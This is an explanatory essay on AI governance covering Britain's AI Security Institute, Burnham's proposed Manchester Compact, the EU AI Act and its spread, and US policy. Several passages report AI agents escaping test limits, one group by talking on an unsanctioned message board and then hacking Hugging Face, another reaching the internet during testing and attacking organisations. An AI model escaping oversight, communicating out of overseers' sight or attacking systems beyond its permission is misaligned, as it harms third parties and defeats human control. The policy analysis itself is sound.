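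Kyle never introduced the bill. By the summer of 2025 ministers were discussing a broader bill that would also settle the copyright dispute between AI companies and the creative industries, and they had delayed it to the next session of Parliament. The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill either. Instead, the government proposed regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision with some of the usual rules relaxed. Sandboxes may help a hospital test a diagnostic tool, but they impose no duties on frontier AI developers.

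### Paris and a new name for the institute

The third summit in the series Britain started took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but Britain and the United States did not. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, the meeting was about showing commitment to faster AI development and adapting to "post-election political realities", and the appetite for significant regulation seemed to have waned.

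Downing Street said the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security. Three days after the summit, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse. This narrowed its work somewhat, since ministers had listed bias among its subjects in 2023, but it continued to test frontier models.

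Britain's explanation for refusing to sign had some merit. The Paris text contained little on severe risks, and the head of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity for much the same reason. But Britain's own Bletchley declaration was also rather general, and Britain could have signed the Paris text while criticising its gaps.

### Did fear of Washington stop the bill?

Many people in Westminster had a simpler explanation: ministers did not want to annoy Donald Trump. In late February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing unnamed Labour sources, that the government had delayed the bill to stay in line with his administration and worried that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The timing fits, as Vice-President JD Vance had just told the Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and Britain was hoping to escape American tariffs. That September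 the two governments signed a technology agreement, and American companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain around the same time.

Ministers did not accept this account. On Paris, the prime minister's spokesman said he was not aware of the American position, and a government source denied that Britain was currying favour. On the bill, ministers cited copyright and the need to consult. The copyright argument is weak, because ministers had created the problem by widening the bill. A short law on testing could have gone ahead without settling copyright.

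Still, Trump cannot fully explain Britain's reluctance to legislate. Labour's first King's Speech hedged on legislation four months before he won his second election. Sunak had declined to legislate while Biden was president, even as Washington was ordering developers to report on their most powerful models. Britain depended on foreign-owned labs as much then as it does now, for investment, for the models its people use, and for AISI's access to models. That dependence probably accounts for most of the reluctance, and Trump's return probably made a quarrel with Washington more damaging. A firmer conclusion is difficult because the direct evidence about ministers' motives comes from anonymous sources.

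The UK's restraint in regulating AI did not win lasting goodwill from the US, which suspended the two countries' technology agreement in December 2025 as part of a wider dispute about British trade barriers.

### A broker without a bill

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and soon disbanded the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which included AISI. Saran (2026), in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, reported that this put the government under pressure in the Lords to say what would happen to funding and strategy for AI and science. Burnham appointed a minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, who attends cabinet, but Burnham later admitted that he had needed persuading.

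That July, several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. They then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. AISI's founders had worried about this sort of incident. On 4 September, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether the developers' voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

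More than 70 MPs and peers wanted to go much further and asked Burnham to back MP Alex Sobel's proposal to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 15 September 2026).

A week later Burnham had his own plan to seek a global agreement on AI, with Britain as an "honest broker", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. He would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies that includes the United States, China and the EU. On the same day Wingate (2026), in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, reported that Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for AI to remain under human control and for mandatory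 steps before a model's release.

A broker may have good reason not to sign, since China or the United States might distrust a chair who had already committed to someone else's text. But Burnham made human control his central demand two months later. This suggests that ministers did not object to the Finnish principle, and that the word "mandatory" was the more likely obstacle.

On domestic law, Narayan (2026) wrote in a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, the chair of the Commons business committee, that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He named no intervention and gave no date.

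### AISI's letter

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and he published their letter the next day. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), they warned that companies were now using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. If the process went far enough, AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The directors said it was "highly uncertain" how far the process would go. They also believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them.

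Their case rests on two claims. The first is that AI development is becoming automated. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the letter cited OpenAI's own valuation of the work its research agents did in September, which was roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. This shows heavy use, but it is a poor measure of how much the agents contributed, because a company can run many agents on unimportant work.

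The letter's other claim is that nobody has the tools to control such systems. The directors wrote that there are "no known methods" for making a model reliably do what its developers want, and they saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. This is the stronger of the letter's two claims, and it does not depend on a forecast about self-improvement. Even if progress slowed, governments would still have to decide what to do about powerful systems whose developers cannot be sure they will behave as intended.

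### The proposal of 30 November

Burnham presented the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of Commons committee chairs who question the prime minister. An attack three days earlier on the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, helped his case. He said the attackers had used AI tools. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he also told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

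Those attacks are evidence that people misuse AI, but they reveal little about whether a developer could lose control of a model that improves itself. That risk was the letter's subject and the main reason Burnham gave for a global agreement. The two problems also need different remedies, since better protection for government computers helps against misuse but does almost nothing to prevent a loss of control.

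Burnham called the agreement he wants a Manchester Compact. It is a proposal, and no other government has to do anything because of it. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for it:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
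- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

The first guardrail describes a result that, by AISI's own account, nobody knows how to guarantee. Read strictly, it would forbid the release of any frontier model today. Governments will presumably read it more loosely, as a requirement to monitor systems and have a way to shut them down, and negotiators would have to specify how much of each is enough.

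The second and third are much closer to being rules, because a developer either meets the deadline for an incident report or misses it. Burnham told MPs that the independent experts might work inside the labs, which the written statement did not mention. Experts there could watch a model during training, when the developer can still change it, whereas AISI originally planned to test finished models before release.

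The fourth guardrail may cause the most trouble, although it sounds the most harmless. Burnham told the committee it meant concentrating models "in the hands of good actors". A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot restrict the model to good actors, and many of the best open models are Chinese, so China could reasonably think the guardrail is aimed at its industry. If Britain means only that developers should refuse to help criminals, it could avoid a pointless dispute by writing that down.

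Before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026, where the presidency passes to Britain, AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion. Burnham is also opening AISI's expertise to other countries, and has offered developers AISI's help with independent evaluation of their models. The offer to other governments may be the most practical part of the plan, because a country could learn what a model can do without building its own testing institute. That would also reduce duplication among the institutes that followed Bletchley.

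The statement cites £500 million from the latest Budget for three purposes: testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. This is in addition to £200 million from the last Spending Review, the government's multi-year budget for departments. The Prime Minister's Office did not say how the £500 million is divided or describe separately what the £200 million pays for. A good part of the combined £700 million will go on UK cyber defence, so the total is not AISI's budget.

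### Principles first, law later

MPs asked Burnham whether he would bring in an AI bill. He indicated that governments should agree common principles before Britain legislated further, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He wants agreement on the compact at the November 2027 G20 summit, and there is no timetable for a British law. If ministers wait for the summit, any bill will come about two years after the deadline Kyle set himself.

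There is a reasonable argument for this order. In the two-country example with open markets, a government that is strict on its own does worst, so it has reason to wait for a deal that binds both. But even after agreeing on principles, either country would still gain by quietly relaxing its rules. Without checks, the compact would be only a statement of good intentions, so it would depend on its third guardrail. If outsiders can check developers, each government has some assurance that the others are keeping their word.

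The argument also depends on a British law adding to companies' costs. The EU already requires much of what Burnham wants, including incident reports, from developers of the most powerful models sold there. A British duty to send the same report to AISI would cost those companies very little, so it seems unlikely to make a lab leave London.

Parliament has grown impatient, and in September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law with duties proportionate to the risk, stronger independent oversight and more transparency. The government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators, as the 2023 white paper had. Byrne noted that his own committee had set out many of Burnham's principles in a report a fortnight before the hearing. Britain has signed but not ratified the Council of Europe's AI treaty, so it could take on one set of international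 obligations by ratifying it, without waiting for anyone else.

Burnham conceded that governments might have to start applying safeguards before the 2027 summit, but he has few legal tools for that. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is still before Parliament, would bring data centres and IT contractors under tougher rules. They and essential services, such as water companies, would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill would also let ministers add further requirements, but Burnham accepted that it does not deal with the wider problems of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's description of the bill includes no requirement for AI companies to report when their own agents break out.

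### What AISI can offer, and what it depends on

Burnham told MPs that AISI was a "global asset" and credited Sunak for it. As chair, the UK would have no large market to close off and no AI law for others to copy, so it would need something else to offer. Technical knowledge that other governments lack is a good candidate.

The AI Security Institute found that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If the newer figure is right, restricting who may use a closed model gives about half a year of protection before something similar is free to download. A compact that covered only American labs would then protect people for a short time at best.

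AISI has also published research on persuasion in the journal *Science*. In experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain, the training and instructions developers gave a model after its basic training increased its persuasiveness more than tailoring its arguments to the individual did. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Kyle had dropped bias and free speech from AISI's work in 2025, but its research on political influence continued. Daws (2026) reported in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* that AISI added technical guidance in October 2026 on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models.

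AISI does much of this work with the labs' consent, which they can withhold, as Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro showed. Google DeepMind and AISI have since extended their collaboration in a new memorandum of understanding on research, a kind of agreement that governments use when they do not intend to enforce it in court. AISI's directors had to cite OpenAI's own figure for the pace of automated research, because testing a finished model would not have told them how much of the company's research its agents do.

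Byrne gave MPs another example of what companies can do when outside evaluation needs their consent. He said Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator had published on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions are sensible, since a full account of a safeguard can help someone defeat it. But readers outside the company cannot tell which redactions are sensible and which merely suit the company, and an evaluator that needs to be invited back has a reason not to complain.

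Some people also move between the British government and the AI labs. Matt Clifford, who represented Sunak at Bletchley, has taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic. He intended to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what stopped commercially valuable information from reaching his new employer. The case suggests that the government and the labs recruit from the same small group, though it proves nothing about AISI's tests, since Clifford does not run AISI.

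AISI's position has become harder as calls for regulation grow. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, written for the parliamentary magazine The House, credited it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they build more powerful agents, but described its position as delicate. The worry about giving AISI legal powers is that they would damage its relationship with the labs. Engineers who now talk freely to AISI's researchers might send everything through lawyers, and the labs might hand over only what the statute required. AISI would also have to follow formal procedures and defend its decisions in court, which could slow it down and make scientists less keen to work there.

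These are good reasons not to let AISI license models or block their release, at least for now. They are weaker reasons to reject a duty to report incidents, or a duty to tell AISI before releasing a model above some level of capability. Britain could enforce either duty without threatening to cut itself off from a foreign model, because Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all have staff and property in London, where a court can fine them. The labs could shrink those offices in response, but a reporting duty seems a small reason to do so.

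A limited law of this kind would also help Burnham abroad. At present he is asking other governments to accept obligations that Britain has not imposed on anyone. With the law in place, he could ask them to adopt a rule that Britain had tried, and show them what the reports looked like and how much they cost to produce.

### Britain needs Washington and Beijing

The labs may be more willing to accept rules than ministers used to assume. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the weekend before his statement and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. He told MPs he had picked up from some in the AI world that "intervention is needed". He also attributed the word "guardrails" to President Trump, apparently to make the plan sound less foreign in Washington.

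LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reported on 4 December that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had signed ten principles for the responsible development of AI. All the signatories it names are American. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that works on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the principles in about two months. They are called the Dumfries House Principles, after the Scottish house where King Charles had invited AI companies and others to a meeting. The agreement shows that companies will sign principles at a king's request, but the charity cannot make them comply.

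In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, written for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on preventing a loss of control over AI, but needs the United States and China on board. The United States has said it will press G20 members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. A Politico analysis, relayed in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), lists obstacles including American reservations, Chinese ambitions, disagreements inside the British government, warnings from technology companies and a very tight schedule.

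The compact as Burnham has described it includes no new organisation, perhaps deliberately, so it does not directly conflict with the American position. It also leaves open who would do the checking under the third guardrail. National institutes could do it, with AISI helping those that lack the staff, but the United States would have to accept British or Chinese findings about American models, or at least publish its own in a form that others could trust. China would have to do the same with findings about Chinese models.

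Politico compared Burnham's plan with Gordon Brown's efforts as the last British leader to chair the G20, when he brought governments together to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crash. Brown had advantages that Burnham lacks. The crash had already hurt every large economy, and each had financial regulators with legal powers to carry out what the leaders agreed. At the London summit in April 2009, the leaders also set up a new body, the Financial Stability Board, whereas Washington now wants to avoid creating a new body for AI. Britain secured the 2009 agreement, but the board's secretariat went to Basel in Switzerland.

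If the United States refuses, Burnham could still seek an agreement among willing countries. The other G20 leaders did this in November 2025, when they adopted a declaration at the Johannesburg summit despite an American boycott. That was awkward but workable for a text on development or debt. But a frontier AI compact without the United States would lack the government with the most direct authority over OpenAI and Anthropic, and the remaining members would have to rely on what those companies chose to show them.

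## The EU AI Act and the spread of its rules

Unlike the British government, the European Commission can order the developers of frontier AI to hand over information, and can fine them if they refuse. Its powers come from the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. The member states' governments announced at the time that the law could "set a global standard", as Crum (2025) recounts in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* They had some reason to hope so, because the GDPR had already inspired data protection laws in California and Brazil, and companies such as Apple and Google had adopted its standards worldwide.

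### How a large market exports its rules

The law professor Anu Bradford gave this process its name. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU spreads its rules without needing international institutions or other countries' cooperation. In a later interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, set out five conditions that a government must meet to do this:

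- Its consumer market is so large that few global companies can afford to leave it.
- It has the experts and institutions to write detailed rules and enforce them.
- It wants strict rules. A company that meets the strictest standard will often meet the laxer ones too.
- Its rules apply to something that cannot easily leave. Capital can move to another country, but consumers mostly stay where they are.
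- Companies find it impractical or too expensive to make a separate version for the strict market.

The last condition matters most in her theory because it explains why companies follow EU rules everywhere in some fields and only in Europe in others. The obstacle to keeping separate standards may be legal, since two global companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in the next. A company may also be technically unable to separate European users' data from everyone else's, or may lose economies of scale by doing so. Some companies keep a single standard to protect their reputation, so that customers elsewhere do not feel they are treated worse than Europeans. If all five conditions hold, Bradford expects the rules of the stricter of two equally powerful regulators to prevail, which is the opposite of a race to the bottom.

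Lawyers speak of a de facto Brussels effect when a company applies EU rules to customers in countries that do not require it, and of a de jure effect when a government writes similar rules into its own law. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, distinguishes both from extraterritorial application, where EU law covers foreign companies. For example, the AI Act binds an American developer when it serves customers in France.

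### One version or two

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) made the most detailed forecast for AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, written when the Act was still a proposal. In their analysis, a company first decides whether to stay in the EU market. If it stays, it then decides whether to sell the EU version everywhere or build another for the rest of the world.

That second decision depends largely on how early in development the two versions have to split, or "fork". A rule about training data forces an early fork, because a developer that wants a different model for other markets must train a separate one. A rule requiring a chatbot to tell users that it is a machine allows a late fork, because the developer only has to add a line of text for users in Europe. When Europe tightened its rules on driver assistance in 2018, Tesla restricted Autopilot there through a software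 update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

Suppose a hypothetical developer earns €20 billion a year outside the EU, and an EU rule makes its model slightly worse. Selling the EU version everywhere would lose it 2% of those sales, or €400 million, but training a second model would cost €1 billion, so it sells the EU version everywhere. If it earned €60 billion outside the EU, the loss would rise to €1.2 billion, and training a second model would be cheaper. If the rule instead bans a feature that the developer can switch off for European users for €1 million, it will switch the feature off only in Europe.

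A safety test is an even stronger case than a rule on training data. A developer that tests whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon gains nothing by testing a European copy separately, because the result holds in every country where it sells that model. The AI Act also bans most software that infers employees' emotions at work, but a company that sells call-centre software with this feature can disable it for European customers and keep offering it in Texas.

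However, a developer's response to a bad test result need not apply worldwide. Developers add many safeguards after a model's basic training, by training it to refuse certain requests or by filtering its answers. Siegmann and Anderljung left open whether such late changes would be enough to meet EU rules. If they are enough, a developer could in principle remove them outside Europe. It would have little reason to remove safeguards concerning weapons, since few customers would pay for a model without them, but more reason to remove safeguards that annoy ordinary users.

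### What the Act requires of model developers

The Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers must document their models, give the companies that build on them the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses systemic risk.

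A code of practice published by the Commission in July 2025 turns these duties into specific steps. Developers do not have to sign it, but those that don't must show another way that they comply with the Act, and regulators would probably examine them more closely, according to interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice*. Most of the biggest developers signed "despite their misgivings", TechInformed reported. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it refused to sign any of the code, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*.

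The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and have a model withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

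### Bradford's conditions and frontier models

The EU market is large enough to get foreign AI companies to accept its rules. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had doubts about the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but they accepted it, and an important reason was that they wanted to keep selling in Europe. It is less certain that the Commission would ever order a leading model off the market, since Europe, like Britain, relies largely on foreign models. A fine would penalize the company while leaving its model available.

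The EU's regulatory capacity is strong at the centre and patchy elsewhere. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after its powers took effect. The member states supervise most other AI systems. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact. The delay matters a good deal for hiring software but hardly at all for frontier models, which the AI Office supervises.

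Strictness is the most doubtful condition for a Brussels effect. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compared a draft of the code's safety chapter with public documents from more than a dozen companies. For most of the measures, at least five companies had already published something relevant. Siegmann and Anderljung had thought it plausible that some widely available models already met many of the requirements then proposed for high-risk systems. The EU's rules for AI models therefore came partly from the companies. Making them law still matters, since a company can drop a voluntary policy whenever it becomes inconvenient. But a developer's use of the same safety tests worldwide is, by itself, weak evidence of a Brussels effect, because the developer may have run them anyway.

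The Act's duties apply to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, so a developer cannot avoid them by moving its laboratory, although it can withhold a product from Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung warned that research might move out of the EU if the law regulated it regardless of whether a product reached the market. The final Act exempts most research, which reduces that danger but creates a gap that now matters for enforcement.

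Whether separate versions are too expensive depends on the rule. After earlier EU digital laws, some American companies redesigned only their European services, according to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* A frontier developer can do the same with a product feature, but copyright rules are more expensive to confine to Europe because they restrict the data used to train a model. This may explain some of the resistance to the code. xAI singled out copyright as overreach when it declined to sign the rest of the code. Labels and watermarks on AI-generated content are cheap to confine to Europe, but Siegmann and Anderljung thought companies might keep labels everywhere because removing them could look dishonest. More than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, have signed a separate EU code on marking such content.

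Siegmann and Anderljung predicted a Brussels effect for foundation models if complying with EU rules required fundamental changes to the models. So far the safety rules have mostly required developers to formalise tests that several of them had said they were already running. The forecast was right about how the effect would work, but the EU has not yet required much that would test it.

### About a hundred companies

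The best numbers on companies other than the frontier labs come from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which examined disclosures from 2,973 companies worldwide. Only 13% of them, or about 390, had any formal framework for governing AI, and just over half of those, about 205, cited the AI Act. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that 47% of the companies citing the Act have their headquarters outside the EU. That is about 96 companies, or roughly 3% of the sample.

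Even these companies may not be following EU rules by choice. Hajdari writes that they have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but she also notes that it covers any organisation whose AI systems people use in the EU. American firms are the largest group, at 35% of the foreign total, and many of them sell heavily in Europe. The foundation counted what companies disclosed, so we cannot tell from its count whether an American hospital gets the same safeguards as a French one. It concludes that the effect is visible but "not yet broad-based", which seems about right and perhaps slightly generous.

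### South Korea, Vietnam and Brazil

Governments have borrowed from the Act more visibly than companies have. South Korea and Vietnam have passed general AI laws that resemble it, and Brazil's Senate has approved a similar bill.

| Law | Like the EU Act | Unlike the EU Act |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Extra duties for "high-impact" uses such as hiring, lending and health care; labels on AI-generated content; a local representative for large foreign providers | No banned uses; safety duties start at ten times the EU's computing threshold; maximum fine of 30 million won, about $20,000 |
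| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026 | Duties that rise with risk; conformity checks for high-risk systems; labels on AI-generated content | Three risk levels, with forbidden acts in a separate list that also protects national security; a state fund for AI development |
| Brazil's bill, as the Senate approved it in December 2024 | A short list of banned uses; duties for high-risk systems; fines linked to revenue | Broader rights for people affected by AI decisions; payment to authors whose work trains a model |

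South Korea's law keeps much of the Act's structure but has far weaker penalties. A developer that could be fined €600 million under the EU's Act could be fined less than €20,000 under South Korea's, and the Korean government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. This roughly fits Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast that the Act would be copied most readily by countries that are smaller than the United States and China and have no large AI companies of their own to object. South Korea has several, including Naver and LG. Brazil's senators, by contrast, added protections that the EU had left out.

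It is hard to say how much of this the EU caused. Siegmann and Anderljung acknowledge that a country may adopt similar rules because it has the same problem. They also describe several ways a law can spread, including imitation, trade pressure and lobbying by companies that already comply with EU rules. Lobbying by exporters seems a poor explanation. Exporters would want rules that match the EU's closely enough for them to reuse their paperwork, but these laws differ from the EU's in their risk categories, thresholds and penalties. Legislators more probably copied the EU law's general structure and wrote the details themselves.

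Crum's alternative to the Brussels effect describes this better. He expects governments facing an uncertain technology to watch one another and copy selectively, with no single rule-setter. South Korea's computing threshold supports his view, since it matches the one in Biden's 2023 executive order and not the EU's. Such borrowing suits each country's circumstances but also produces some fragmentation. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that governments competing over AI have to trade off the risks of regulatory arbitrage and fragmentation, and that groups of like-minded countries may try to harmonise their rules as a result.

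Some countries that followed the EU's design have also put their rules into effect before the EU. South Korea's rules on high-impact uses and Vietnam's on high-risk systems took effect in early 2026, although Vietnam gave existing systems extra time. The EU's high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. South Korean and Vietnamese legislators therefore copied a design that nobody had tried, and the EU may learn from their experience whether it works.

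### The digital omnibus

The EU postponed its high-risk rules with less than a week to spare. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to AI used for such purposes as hiring, credit and policing. On 27 July an amending law came into force, known as the digital omnibus on AI. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by an international law firm, sets out the main changes:

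- The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.
- Fewer systems count as high-risk, because AI that merely assists users or improves performance is not automatically a safety component.
- Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, where previously they had to ensure a sufficient level of it.
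- Generators of synthetic content already on the market got until 2 December 2026 to add watermarks.
- The EU banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or fake intimate images of real people without their consent.
- The AI Office gained supervision of some AI systems built on a developer's own model, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines.

The European Commission presented its proposal as part of a programme to make Europe more competitive and reduce the burden on business. It had earlier estimated that the rules for high-risk systems would add 6–10% to the cost of developing one, and a study it had commissioned put the figure as high as 17%. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. That September Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank and author of a report on the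 EU's economy, also called for a pause to the high-risk rules.

The American government also put pressure on the EU. Vance had attacked excessive regulation in a speech in Paris, and in August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory. His main targets were digital taxes and the EU's laws on online platforms, but Crum lists American pressure, and similar demands from European companies and politicians, among the reasons the Commission considered pausing the AI Act. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) observed that many countries were moving away from hard regulation of AI.

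### Repair or retreat?

The delay could be the start of a race to the bottom with the United States, or a way to fix a law that companies could not yet follow.

The case for repair starts with the delays to the technical standards meant to tell companies how to comply. The national authorities that would supervise companies were also late, as was the system for approving the bodies that assess their products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the omnibus, gives these delays as the reason the burden was heavier than expected. In August 2026, a manufacturer could have faced a legal duty to pass an assessment with no finished standard to build to and, in some countries, nobody ready to assess its product. Enforcing the rules on time would have punished companies for the EU's delays. The omnibus also added new bans and widened the AI Office's powers, which a government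 that only wanted to deregulate would have had little reason to do.

The best evidence for a retreat is the changes that the late standards do not explain. Finished standards would not have made it easier to train staff, so the softer duty on AI literacy is simply a cut to the rules. The Commission originally proposed that the high-risk rules start soon after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. The final law fixed those dates, so companies get the full extension even if the standards arrive early. This gives companies certainty, but people turned down for a job or a loan by a faulty system may wait longer for protection than the late standards require.

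The EU's choice of which rules to relax also looks more like a response to its own industry and its own missed deadlines than an attempt to undercut Washington. In the two-country example, a government is tempted to be lax when much of the harm falls on other countries. The EU instead delayed high-risk rules on hiring and credit, where nearly all the harm falls on its own residents, and kept the duties on frontier models, where much more of the harm could fall abroad. American pressure would probably also have led it to do the opposite, since the model rules fall mainly on American companies and the high-risk rules weigh heavily on European manufacturers and employers.

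The delay was mostly corrective, but it also weakened the rules somewhat, in ways that suited European business. It could still become a retreat from regulation if the EU postpones the rules again once the standards are finished.

### The first enforcement steps

The AI Office used its new powers almost immediately, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the requests went to dozens of companies and covered safety, cybersecurity and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission was ready to take every necessary step to make companies comply.

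The requests came after AI agents escaped during the summer. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and a version of Anthropic's Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post, and he urged the AI Office to be more active. However, Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act.

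In October the Commission sent both companies further questions about the breaches, including whether they had affected any EU-based organisations. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission may open formal investigations in December 2026 or January 2027. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission would say only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Neither company had been fined or formally accused of breaking the Act by then.

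The companies' best defence is probably the research exemption. The Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Both escapes happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were already disputing the Act's reach in October. The Commission could reply that the developers failed in their duty to assess their models' risks, and that a test which ends with a break-in at another company has taken place in real-world conditions. But the developers had not meant to test their agents in those conditions, and the Act's drafters may have had planned trials in mind. Much could depend on whether the models were already on sale in Europe. OpenAI could also point out that it disclosed the Hugging Face hack in July, before the Commission's powers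 began, although the duties had by then applied for almost a year.

How far the Act can spread will depend partly on whether the Commission can penalise careless testing in, for example, a Californian laboratory. If it can, the developer will have to make its tests safer for everyone, because it cannot keep a separate, better-guarded laboratory for the models it sells in Europe. If the exemption protects such tests, the Act will have much less influence over testing, the stage of development that developers find hardest to split by market.

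## The United States: opposing new global institutions

Donald Trump's administration wants other countries to regulate AI as lightly as it does and to buy American models and chips, and it opposes creating a global AI regulator. It can't spread its approach the way the EU spreads the AI Act, because foreign companies have few US federal AI rules to follow and so no reason to lobby for the same rules at home. It has to rely on diplomacy, trade pressure and the example of a successful industry.

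The United States also has less to gain than Britain from hosting an institution. Most of the leading AI developers are American, which gives Washington more authority over them than any other government has. A global body would probably weaken that authority.

### From Paris to New Delhi

Vance set out the position on 11 February 2025, in his Paris speech against excessive regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes his accusation that authoritarian governments were using AI for surveillance and propaganda. Vance also suggested that big companies may ask for safety rules to protect themselves from smaller competitors. He wanted other countries to choose the United States as their partner in AI.

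The White House turned this into a programme in July 2025 with its AI Action Plan. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* describes the plan's "full-stack" export packages, which combine several AI technologies in a single offer. The government would help arrange the deals and could support them through the US International Development Finance Corporation, a public lender. It would give priority to countries that join "America's AI alliance" and adopt matching export controls against American adversaries. The plan also supports open models, partly in the hope that American ones will become the standard in business and research.

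A country that runs its hospitals and ministries on American AI models accepts many of the developers' decisions about safety without passing a law. It also becomes less able to threaten to exclude those developers. The export programme could therefore restrain foreign regulators even if American officials never mentioned regulation to them.

In June 2026 the US administration temporarily barred foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including for close European allies, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). The ban gave foreign buyers a reason not to trust the United States as a supplier, and governments that depend on American AI now have to plan for losing it at short notice.

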